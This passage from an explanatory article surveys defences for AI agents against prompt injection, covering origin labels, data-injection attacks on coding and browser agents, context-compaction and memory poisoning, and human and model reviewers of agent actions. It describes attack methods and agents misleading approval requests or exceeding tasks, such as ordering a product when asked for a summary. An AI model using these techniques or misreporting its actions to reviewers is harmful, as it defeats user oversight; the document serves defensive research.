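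If both runs always finish, *μ* and *ν* must be identical. Otherwise, the statistical distance between them can't exceed the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. If one run fails to finish 2% of the time and the other 4%, an observer who sees only finished results can find a difference of at most three percentage points.

Garby and colleagues prove this for every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it. A computer has checked the proof, which applies to the same interpreter that calls the model, so the software is less likely to differ from the theory. LLMbda avoids CaMeL's error with skipped branches by stopping a run if a secret condition would change something public, such as the planner's conversation.

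CaMeL's retry loop can leak a secret bit by bit because it sits outside the interpreter. LLMbda keeps retries inside the tracked program, so the labels from a failed attempt carry over to the next. These accumulated labels would soon make every plan untrusted, so Garby and colleagues' agent first tests its plan on simulated tools that contain no outside data. It runs the plan on the real tools only if the plan works on the simulated ones.

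### The reply from CaMeL's side

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) responds to these criticisms and extends CaMeL to groups of agents. Ilia Shumailov worked on both this paper and the original CaMeL. The paper accepts that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an implicit flow through a skipped branch, and that its own version has the same flaw because it uses the same interpreter. It argues that its design would be sound with an interpreter that tracked these flows correctly, and lists fixing the flaw as important future work.

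They answer that their version doesn't have the retry-loop leak because it never retries a failed run. That answer is fair for an assistant that handles one request at a time, but weaker for an agent that responds to events, because a stranger can start another run by filing another issue. If the agent has access to a secret and the stranger can tell whether each run failed, repeated events can leak the secret just as retries would. Besides limiting runs, the operator could hide failures from outsiders.

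Peters-Gill and colleagues also note that their design does not achieve full noninterference because it permits branch steering. Noninterference forbids untrusted data from influencing which branch is taken whenever that choice affects a trusted result. A labelling agent could never meet that standard if its labels had to count as trusted, because its purpose is to choose labels based on issues that strangers write.

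Garby and colleagues' proof holds only if the developer labels every data source correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive tool. A program can also endorse untrusted data, which lets the data pass the integrity checks, but the proof's guarantee that secrets are protected still holds.

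## What happens when the system is wrong about where data came from?

Origin tracking derives the label of a summary or a translation from the labels of its inputs. But the developer has to assign the label of data that has just arrived, such as an email, usually in a line of code for each data source. If the developer wrongly labels a stranger's email as trusted, everything computed from it has the same error, and the policy check accepts the stranger's value as trusted.

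Narisetty and colleagues treat this first assignment as the foundation of the whole approach, and found it under-specified in every system they surveyed. They expect deployments to fail at this step, where a developer has to decide which header, stretch of text or upstream agent to trust.

### Who delivered, posted and wrote the text

The service that delivers an event, the account that posted its text and the person who wrote the words can all be different. For example, a maintainer called Ana might receive a customer's complaint by email and paste it into a new GitHub issue. A webhook signature confirms that GitHub sent the payload, and GitHub's login system confirms that Ana's account posted the issue, but neither shows that a customer wrote the complaint.

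An attack on users of Sentry was possible because coding agents confused the service that delivered a report with whoever wrote it. Sentry collects error reports from running software and has to accept them from any copy of a customer's program, so outsiders can submit reports too. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how researchers at Tenet Security exploited this by planting text in reports. Coding agents that fetched the reports mistook the text for Sentry's own advice on fixing an error and ran code the researchers had chosen.

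Tenet confirmed the flaw against more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It found at least 2,388 organisations exposed. Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't prevent the attack. The attack begins when a developer asks an agent to fix unresolved errors, but an agent that starts whenever Sentry raises an alert would read the same text without a developer asking. Its operator would have to label the text of every error report untrusted, even if the operator trusts Sentry.

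When a service records who posted something, the operator can label the text by account. But the customer's words in Ana's issue still get Ana's label, which is wrong. Narisetty and colleagues repeat Willison's warning that if an attacker can trick a trusted user into pasting hostile text, the labels are wrong from the start. Published systems mostly accept this risk. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts anything a user pastes into a message as the user's own.

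An attacker who steals a trusted account also gets its trust label. This is a realistic risk on GitHub, where the September campaign probably used stolen accounts. Origin tracking can't detect the theft, and Fei and colleagues' security proof for their own defence assumes that no attacker can influence a trusted channel. An operator can still limit what a trusted account's text can make the agent do. If the labelling agent can only add labels, a thief using Ana's account can do no more through the agent than a stranger could.

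### When nobody assigns a label

Microsoft has released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledged in May that the framework treated unlabelled tools as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. If a developer had added a tool for reading customers' emails and forgotten to label it, the framework would have treated every customer as a trusted source. Microsoft asked users whether it should adopt a stricter default.

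By June, Microsoft's documentation said that the output of an unlabelled tool was treated as untrusted and public by default. This is safer for integrity but doesn't help with secrecy, since an agent could still publish what it read from a private database that someone forgot to label. The documentation also describes a fallback in which a tool with no declared label takes the combined label of its inputs. That suits a tool that summarises text, but it would be wrong for one that fetches a web page, because a trusted address can lead to a page that strangers wrote.

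The stricter default covers only tool output. An unlabelled content item still counts as trusted and public, so the system seems to remain at risk of trusting a payload placed in the agent's opening message.

Microsoft suggests that developers first run FIDES with enforcement switched off and read the log to see which calls it would have blocked. This is a good way to find legitimate calls that the policy would stop. It won't reveal a stranger's text that has been wrongly labelled as trusted, because the policy check would pass that text and log nothing.

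### One payload with several origins

A GitHub issue's payload contains both fields set by GitHub, such as the author's account name, and text written by the author. If the system labels the whole payload as trusted, it will treat a stranger's text as if it came from GitHub. Labelling it all as untrusted is safe but discards useful evidence, such as the account name, which a policy needs if it gives maintainers' issues more freedom.

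The sample code in Microsoft's documentation puts the title, body and author's name into one item and labels the whole item untrusted. For tools that return mixed data, Microsoft recommends returning several items, each with its own label, so a developer could put the account name in a separate trusted item. Fei and colleagues also assign trust field by field. In their design, text that someone else wrote stays untrusted even when a trusted tool returns it.

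### A name that code checks and a name that a model reads

Correct labels help only if ordinary code uses them. Suppose an agent should act on suggestions in a GitHub issue's comments only if they come from a maintainer. Code can compare the account name that GitHub attached to each comment with a list of maintainers. The text of a comment can't change the result, because the code reads the name from a separate field.

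A developer might instead give the model the whole discussion, with each author's name shown, and tell it to follow only the maintainers. The names are still correct, but the model receives them in the same token sequence as the comments, so it has to work out who wrote what and can get this wrong.

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider can cause this mistake deliberately. They asked Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to apply a fix that a maintainer had suggested in an issue. These agents normally refuse to run commands from unknown users. But a stranger's comment misled all three into attributing the stranger's suggestion to a maintainer and running the command in it.

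All three agents ask for approval before running a command, but the request repeated the agent's mistake. Claude Code, for example, described the command as the maintainer's suggestion, which gave the user a reason to approve it. In another demonstration, a pull request's description misled the agents into believing they had already examined its code. They approved a harmless change that existed only in the description and merged the malicious one.

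Choi and colleagues call this "agent data injection" and define it by comparison with the more familiar instruction injection. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the trusted data it reads, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of *U*. An instruction injection makes the model behave almost as if *A* were part of *I*, while a data injection makes it behave almost as if *A* were part of *T*. In a data injection, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information about who wrote something or what has already happened.

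### How often models make this mistake

Choi and colleagues first tested six models outside an agent: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 157 test cases, of which 112 used JSON data such as emails, calendar entries and GitHub comments. The models had to answer simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment. Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions correctly.

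Under attack, the models returned the attacker's false information in 31.3% (Gemini 3 Pro) to 43.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the JSON cases. The other 45 cases used descriptions of web pages, where the attacks tried to make the model choose the wrong button. The success rate of these attacks ranged from 33.3% against Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 to 100% against both OpenAI models.

The team then extended AgentDojo with 108 attacks of this kind and ran them against an agent based on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 49.1% succeeded, whereas only 0.2% of the benchmark's 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded against the same agent. The model had therefore become very good at ignoring planted instructions but not at tracking who had written what.

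Systems that look for suspicious content did little to help. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens text before the agent reads it, flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections. AlignmentCheck is a model that checks whether an agent's actions match the user's request. In the data injections the actions did match, and AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through. It referred the other 14 to a person, but for 13 of them it gave an unrelated reason, which could easily mislead the reviewer.

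The architectural defences lowered the success rate by very different amounts:

| Defence | Success rate of the 108 attacks | Reason that attacks succeeded |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 49.1% | The model relied on false information |
| IsolateGPT | 40.7% | The plan stayed the same, but its steps used false values |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | The quarantined model extracted the wrong values |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 23.1% | A bug removed the origin labels |
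| Progent | 22.2% | Some policies didn't restrict the affected argument |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | None succeeded |

IsolateGPT and the policy-free version of CaMeL both protect the plan, but these attacks changed the values passed between its steps, which neither system protects. Progent did better when its policy named the permitted values, but it still allowed any false value that fell within the policy.

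CaMeL's normal mode should have done better than the version without policies, because it tracks where data came from and checks it. Choi and colleagues found that CaMeL's code lost the origin label when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's result. The policy check then had no record that the value came from an outsider, so the two versions differed by only two attacks out of 108. They regard the lost label as an implementation mistake and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

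Strict mode also tracks implicit flows. It stopped every attack, which supports the argument that code can protect against a model's mistakes about where data came from. But the agent completed only 36.5% of its legitimate tasks in strict mode, compared with 86.5% with no defence. Some of the attacks may have failed only because strict mode blocks so much. Progent kept utility at 81.4% while stopping more than half of the attacks that had succeeded against the undefended agent.

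### Making trusted fields harder to imitate

Choi and colleagues also tested a defence with less overhead, which adds a random code to the names of data fields so that an outsider writing text in advance can't predict them. In the tests without an agent, this cut attack success on JSON data to 3.0% at most, and model accuracy stayed the same or fell by a few points. In the AgentDojo test, it cut attack success from 49.1% to 28.7%, with utility at 83.3%. The attacks that still worked mostly distorted calculations over a whole list, such as the total of a user's payments, which didn't depend on any particular field.

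Filtering outsiders' text more aggressively cut attack success on JSON data to a similar level, but accuracy fell to between 67.9% and 72.3%. The filter also damaged legitimate content that the models needed, such as web addresses and file paths. Both defences still rely on the model to identify who wrote what, so they reduce mistakes but don't provide the guarantee that a label checked by code can.

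ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, already gave each button on a page a random identifier, and the web-page attack failed against it. The attack worked against three other web agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. *Agent Data Injection* describes a case in which Claude in Chrome was asked to summarise a page's product reviews and ordered a product instead.

The team reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors before submitting the paper in July 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Forkast adds that the flaws had no CVE identifiers, which security teams use to track known vulnerabilities. Acknowledging a flaw doesn't mean fixing it, and Choi found that the shopping attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than any in the paper. Vendors have since released stronger models, but those models' better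 scores against planted instructions may not carry over to these attacks, because the two rates were so far apart for GPT-5.2.

### When a summary counts as the user's words

An agent can also start with correct labels and lose them as it works. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, the surrounding program has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. The original conversation recorded which words came from the user and which came from a tool, but the summary merges both into a single text written by a model.

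Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the program inserted the summary as a user message. This matters for a defence such as Progent, which writes its policy from the user's request. In the study, Progent wrote a new policy for each request in a session, and after a compaction it treated the summary as the user's words.

In one experiment, the user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which contained no instructions but gave a different account number. After a compaction summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policies from the summary, 290 of 320 (91%) allowed a payment to the attacker's account. With the newer GPT-5.5, 59% did. No policy allowed it when the model worked from the user's own messages instead.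 In a further test, an agent under the summary-based policies paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

When the recent models kept the attacker's details in their summaries, they flagged 219 of 220 planted instructions as suspicious, and the resulting policies rarely permitted the payment. But the models seldom flagged a false account number written as ordinary data. Choi and colleagues found the same weakness in agents that did no summarising.

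Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Consider a system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the statistical distance between what the system reads in the two cases. If *d* is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 85% of the imitations. If the imitation is perfect, *d* is zero and the system accepts both equally often. An instruction to the model is easier to detect because genuine invoices and notices don't usually contain one.

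Leaving the attacker's details out of the summary doesn't always help either. Of 1,472 summaries, 918 omitted them, and none of the resulting policies named the attacker. But some of these policies didn't restrict who could receive a payment. In the banking tests, 78 of the 410 policies written from such summaries would still have allowed the attacker's transfer.

### Keeping the user's words separate

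Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy-writing model different texts. When a user's message arrives, the program attaches a cryptographic code to it, much as a service signs a webhook. At each compaction, it copies these messages unchanged and records their order and number. The policy-writing model sees only messages that pass the checks, while the agent still reads the summary. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets an empty policy that permits no tool calls.

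In 40 AgentDojo runs under attack, Progent without this defence let seven attacks succeed after a compaction, and the agent completed nine of the user's tasks. With the defence, and with the summary presented as a tool result, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 19 tasks, still fewer than the 27 it completed when there was no compaction. The team tested the defence on replayed sessions and hasn't yet built it into a product.

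OpenAI has made a simpler change to the part of Codex that reviews risky actions. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer has attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues altered the summary in a saved session so that it falsely reported a payment request from the user. The old version of the reviewer approved the attacker's payment in 5 of 33 tests, and the new version approved it in none.

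An event-driven agent with a fixed policy avoids much of this problem, because a summary can't change the policy. But a summary can still drop the record of where a value came from, which the policy needs to check, so a system like FIDES has to give the summary the combined label of its inputs. Microsoft is considering letting labels relax after compaction to reduce over-labelling. That would be risky if the summary still contains a stranger's account number or address.

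### Memory that connects separate events

Most event-driven agents start each run from scratch, so a hostile issue affects only the run it starts. Some agents keep notes for later runs, which can carry a stranger's text from one event to the next. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact", then retrieves it weeks later and relies on it in an unrelated task.

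The labelling agent would have this problem if it saved lessons from past issues. A stranger could file an issue that leads it to record a false rule, for example that a certain account belongs to a maintainer. When an issue with a harmless payload arrives a month later, the agent would read that rule as part of its own notes. If the program loads those notes as a user message, as Claude Code does with a project's instruction file, a policy-writing model may also mistake them for the user's words.

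Fei and colleagues cite work by Yedidel Louck on how an agent's memories lose their origin. An agent can summarise hostile text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or an attacker can plant the same claim in several places to make it look well supported. Louck proves that once this has happened, no defence based on a memory's content or its recorded ancestry is sound. The system therefore has to attach the origin when it first writes the memory.

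The label recording where data came from must also be stored where the agent can't edit it. Fei and colleagues built their own version of a simple filter that accepts every stored user message except those marked as summaries. It worked as well as their full defence while all the records stayed inside one program. When the records passed through a file that the agent could write to, an attacker who had already misled the agent could insert old or altered messages, and the filter accepted them. The cryptographic checks rejected these messages, but this protection assumes that the agent can't reach the keys.

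## What if the event has to decide the action?

Even when every origin label is correct, what the agent should do in some tasks depends on a stranger's text. If the task is "if this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar", the operator can't decide in advance whether the agent should create an entry, because that depends on the email. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for defences that check an agent's actions, and say nobody has a principled account of which ones a system can secure.

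A strict policy blocks the task because it requires a trusted decision behind every consequential call, and here the decision depends on text from outside. It blocks honest emails too, because an origin label records only who could have influenced a decision, not what they intended.

### Letting the text choose between fixed answers

The operator can instead let the event have a small, bounded influence on the action, as FIDES does when its quarantined model answers only true or false. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, applies the same idea to bug reports. The agent that sorts the reports never opens them. It calls a program that gives each report to a fresh model with no project files or network access. The program asks one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in the parser, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". It treats all other replies,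 failures and timeouts as "unclear". A hostile report can still take over the fresh model, but that model has nothing to misuse, and only one of the three words reaches the sorting agent.

This works if the operator can list the possible actions beforehand. It doesn't work when a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague emailed, because the email specifies the actions. The system then has to block the task or ask a trusted person.

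### Endorsing the text or approving each action

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Aashish Kolluri and colleagues) uses a to-do list to compare two ways of asking for a user's approval. Suppose an emailed list has ten items, and each requires a consequential call. The user can approve each call separately, which takes ten requests, or read and endorse the email, which takes one. Once the user endorses the email, the system labels it trusted and the agent carries out all ten items without asking again.

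Endorsement saves effort but makes a single judgement matter much more. A user who overlooks one malicious line among ten legitimate ones has authorised it too, and won't see the resulting call. Kolluri and colleagues still require the user to approve each disclosure of private data separately. Their agent can't ask the user to declare the data public, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

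Either way, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, the defence again depends on a human judgement that an attacker can target. That judgement may be very quick, since a GitHub maintainer can endorse an item with a label or a reaction.

### How RTBAS decides when to ask

The simplest approach is to ask before every tool call. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, propose asking only when the system can't establish that a call is safe. RTBAS divides the agent's history into regions, each with labels for integrity and secrecy, and repeats four steps:

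1. A screener picks out the regions that matter for the agent's next step. One version of the screener is a second language model. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input.
2. RTBAS combines the labels of those regions and hides any region whose label is more restrictive than the result.
3. The agent proposes a tool call based on what it can still see.
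4. Code compares the combined label with the tool's policy. If the policy allows the call, it runs. Otherwise, RTBAS asks the user.

In one example, a user asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. Because the shopping list has to come from a website, the purchase depends on untrusted text, so RTBAS requires confirmation. If the history also contained an unrelated private email, the screener could exclude that email, and its label would not affect the purchase.

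RTBAS hides the text that the screener leaves out, so that text doesn't influence the call even when the screener omits it by mistake. The user gets unnecessary requests if the screener selects too much, and the agent may lack information it needs if the screener selects too little. But RTBAS treats any region without a label as trusted and public, so it shares the weakness Microsoft found in its own default.

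Zhong and colleagues used 37 tasks involving private data to test how well RTBAS chooses when to ask the user for confirmation. Asking before every call produced unnecessary requests in 11 tasks. RTBAS with the language-model screener made unnecessary requests in three tasks, but failed to ask in four where it should have.

Zhong and colleagues also ran RTBAS on AgentDojo, where it stopped every attack that violated its policy. The test had no users, so RTBAS skipped every call that would have needed a user's confirmation. Even without attacks, it completed only 33% of the Slack tasks with the attention-based screener and 22% with the language-model screener. Many of these tasks involve reading an untrusted web page and acting on it, which they consider inherently unsafe without confirmation. These scores are a fair guide to how an unattended agent would do on such tasks, since it would also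 have nobody to confirm its calls.

With the labelling agent, the screener would have to select the issue every time, because the label depends on the issue. The operator would therefore have to either let untrusted text determine which of the labels is applied or confirm every label by hand.

### Planning to need fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers have undervalued defences like FIDES by ignoring how many approvals they save. They propose two measures. Let *v*(*τ*) be the number of tool calls in a run *τ* that fail the policy check and so need a person. The "human-in-the-loop load" is the sum of *v*(*τ*) over all the tasks that the agent completes. The other measure is the share of *n* tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

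TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v*(*τ*) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

TCR@0 is a task completion rate that counts only the tasks an agent completes on its own. Earlier studies compared a defended agent's TCR@0 with the score of an undefended agent that had no limit on approvals. This made the defences look as if they greatly reduced task completion, although many real products ask for approval before consequential actions anyway.

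Kolluri and colleagues then built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES. The FIDES planner isn't given the policy in advance, so it may read untrusted text unnecessarily and then be blocked from making consequential calls. PRUDENTIA gives its planner each tool's policy and the current label of the planner's conversation. Before reading a hidden variable, the planner must justify doing so and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. If none of those calls is consequential, it can read the text without involving a person. Otherwise, it can request an endorsement. Code, not the planner, determines whether a call needs approval, so an injection can't make the agent skip the request.

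The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asks before every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a policy check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8. Little of this difference comes from task failures. Failing at more tasks can lower an agent's approval count, since only completed tasks are included, but PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of the tasks when approvals were unlimited and FIDES completed 75.7%.

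On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, PRUDENTIA blocked every attack and needed no approvals. The legitimate tasks in WASP were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. Choosing a label does require the agent to act on a stranger's text, so better planning can't remove that dependence. The measures also rest on the assumption that people approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones.

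### When nobody is there to answer

An agent that needs approval has to wait for it, which defeats much of the purpose of starting it automatically. Someone has to keep checking the queue of requests, and outsiders control how long that queue gets. An attacker could file dozens of harmless issues to tire the reviewer before filing a hostile one.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to having the user review actions, which is to have a language model review them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. If the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

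The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, so hostile text in a web page or file can't influence it directly. An event-triggered workflow could easily undo this protection by pasting a stranger's issue into the prompt, because the issue's text would presumably reach the reviewer as part of the user's message.

### Do reviewers catch bad actions?

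The evidence on human reviewers is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal request. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence of fatigue. The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

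Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But other research points the same way. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval.

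Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found no sign that people who see fewer prompts pay more attention to each one. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Another group first wrote standing rules that allowed, forbade or required a prompt for each type of action. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. The agent also overstepped without an attacker's involvement.

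Reviewers may do better when asked to approve a plan rather than individual requests. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests, but Anthropic found that they reject 39% of plans. They may be correcting the approach to the task rather than looking for danger, but they are evidently reading the plans.

### What an approval request has to show

A reviewer also needs to know what is about to run and where its values came from. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which may reveal the action but not the source of the command's values.

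*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what went into the file.

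In a test, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, 20 per version. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
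| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version quotes the user's restriction and shows the exact file and recipient. It also states the combined effect in a sentence, for example that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. This version's advantage over the full log is uncertain. The interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When violations depended on several earlier steps, the two versions did equally badly, with seven unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

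The facts on the screen have to come from a record that the agent can't write to. Otherwise, a deceived agent passes its mistake on to the reviewer, as when Claude Code told users that a stranger's command was a maintainer's suggestion. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the origin labels themselves, since attackers can't alter them. For the meeting request, the screen would then show who would receive the invitation and that the time and guest list came from an outside sender.

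Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in that study were unsafe, and reviewers who rarely see an attack may be less alert. Hossain and colleagues had more success using the same records to block actions automatically. For two small models, this cut the runs that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7, out of 120 attacks each. They suggest consulting a person only when the records are incomplete. An unattended agent would have to refuse in those cases, which can block legitimate work. When the team removed part of the records, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate runs.

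### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

An operator can also avoid the need for approval by limiting what the agent combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these within a session. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with an empty context, the agent shouldn't run autonomously. It needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

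Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that has all three properties, so a hostile email could make it forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or B by running it where it can reach nothing sensitive. The developer could restrict C by allowing replies only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the internet first, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

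The rule is easy to apply but incomplete. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even without private data. Meta's definition of B partly addresses this objection because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data. If the developer has correctly judged which systems are sensitive, an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much.

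*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) points out that a team of agents can break the rule even if each agent obeys it. One agent might read untrusted email, another might read private records, and both might pass text to a third that can make payments. The paper proposes tracing the connections between agents to find any that can change state and that receive both private data and untrusted text, directly or through other agents. Memory creates a similar gap between sessions, since a new session may load notes that a stranger influenced in an earlier one.

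Meta says the rule supplements established practices such as minimal permissions, and warns that a user may blindly confirm a request. Most event-triggered agents are background processes, and Meta also concedes that the rule fits these badly because human approval may be disruptive or ineffective.

### The labelling agent under the rule

The labelling agent always has property A, because it reads strangers' issues, and the workflow needs C to attach labels, so the maintainers have to remove B. They can run the agent without secrets or private files and give the labelling script a token that can only attach labels. The workflow then satisfies the rule and can run without approval. A stranger can still get a security report labelled as a question, which is the kind of harm Willison had in mind, but a maintainer can correct the label.

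If adding a label starts another workflow that holds the project's secrets, the maintainers have to assess both workflows together. In Cline's case, someone who checked only the issue-sorting job for publishing credentials could have missed the shared cache that connected it to the release job.

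## How does GitHub combine these defences, and what did they miss?

Maintainers who build their own workflow have to spot weaknesses like Cline's shared cache themselves. GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, has much of the protection built in. It combines a fixed action set, trust labels on the data an agent reads, and separate jobs for reading and writing. The tool entered technical preview in February 2026, public preview in June and general release on 28 October (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

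To use the tool, a maintainer writes a file in Markdown, a simple text format, with the settings at the top and a standing instruction in plain English below. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow that runs a coding agent such as Copilot, Claude or Codex. In *Under the hood*, its March 2026 account of the design, GitHub assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and will misuse the channels it does have. The protections therefore have to work even after a prompt injection succeeds.

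### The labelling agent in GitHub's design

Suppose the maintainers rebuild the labelling workflow with this tool. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes each stage. Before any issue arrives, the compiler checks the settings, rejects expressions that would expose secrets, and pins each reusable action to an exact version so nobody can swap in different code later. In strict mode, the default, it also refuses to compile a workflow that gives the agent write permission.

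When a stranger files an issue, the workflow first checks whether their role allows them to start the agent. It then cleans the issue's text by disabling mentions that would notify other users, converting HTML tags into harmless text, removing links to unapproved sites and cutting off very long input. This stops some formatting tricks, but an injection in ordinary prose passes through unchanged because it looks like any other bug report.

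The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment on a temporary machine, with a read-only token. A firewall limits which websites it can contact. Separate containers hold the credentials for the model service and the agent's other tools, and forward the agent's requests. A hijacked agent can still send requests through those containers, but it can't copy the credentials and use them elsewhere.

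After the agent chooses the label "bug", it can only record a request to add it. GitHub keeps the request in a file until the agent has finished. A separate job then looks for signs of an attack. If it finds none, another job, which has permission to edit issues, checks the request and adds the label.

Code controls most of these steps, but two of them depend on a model:

| Step | What happens | What decides the outcome |
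|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The compiler rejects unsafe settings | Code |
| Trigger check | The workflow checks who started the run | Code |
| Input cleaning | The workflow removes risky formatting and links | Code |
| Integrity filtering | A gateway hides content below a chosen level of trust | Code, using maintainers' earlier decisions |
| Agent run | The agent reads the issue and requests changes | A model, within limits that code enforces |
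| Threat detection | A separate job looks for signs of an attack | A model, by default |
| Safe outputs | Other jobs check the requests and carry them out | Code |

### Threat detection by a second model

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the detection job uses the same AI engine as the main workflow unless the operator chooses another. It looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys, and malicious code changes. The model takes in the agent's requests, any code changes and the workflow's prompt, then returns true or false for each kind of threat. The workflow stops before it writes anything if any result is true or if the detection job itself fails, so an attacker gains nothing by crashing the job.

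This layer still has the weaknesses of any model that reads untrusted text. A stranger who controls the agent's output also controls part of what the second model reads, and two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake. Claude Code reduces this risk by withholding the results of tool calls from its automated reviewer.

A hijacked detector can't do direct damage, because it has no write permission and returns only a verdict. At worst it approves everything, leaving only the checks that code performs. Operators can add ordinary security scanners to the job or switch detection off.

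### Safe outputs

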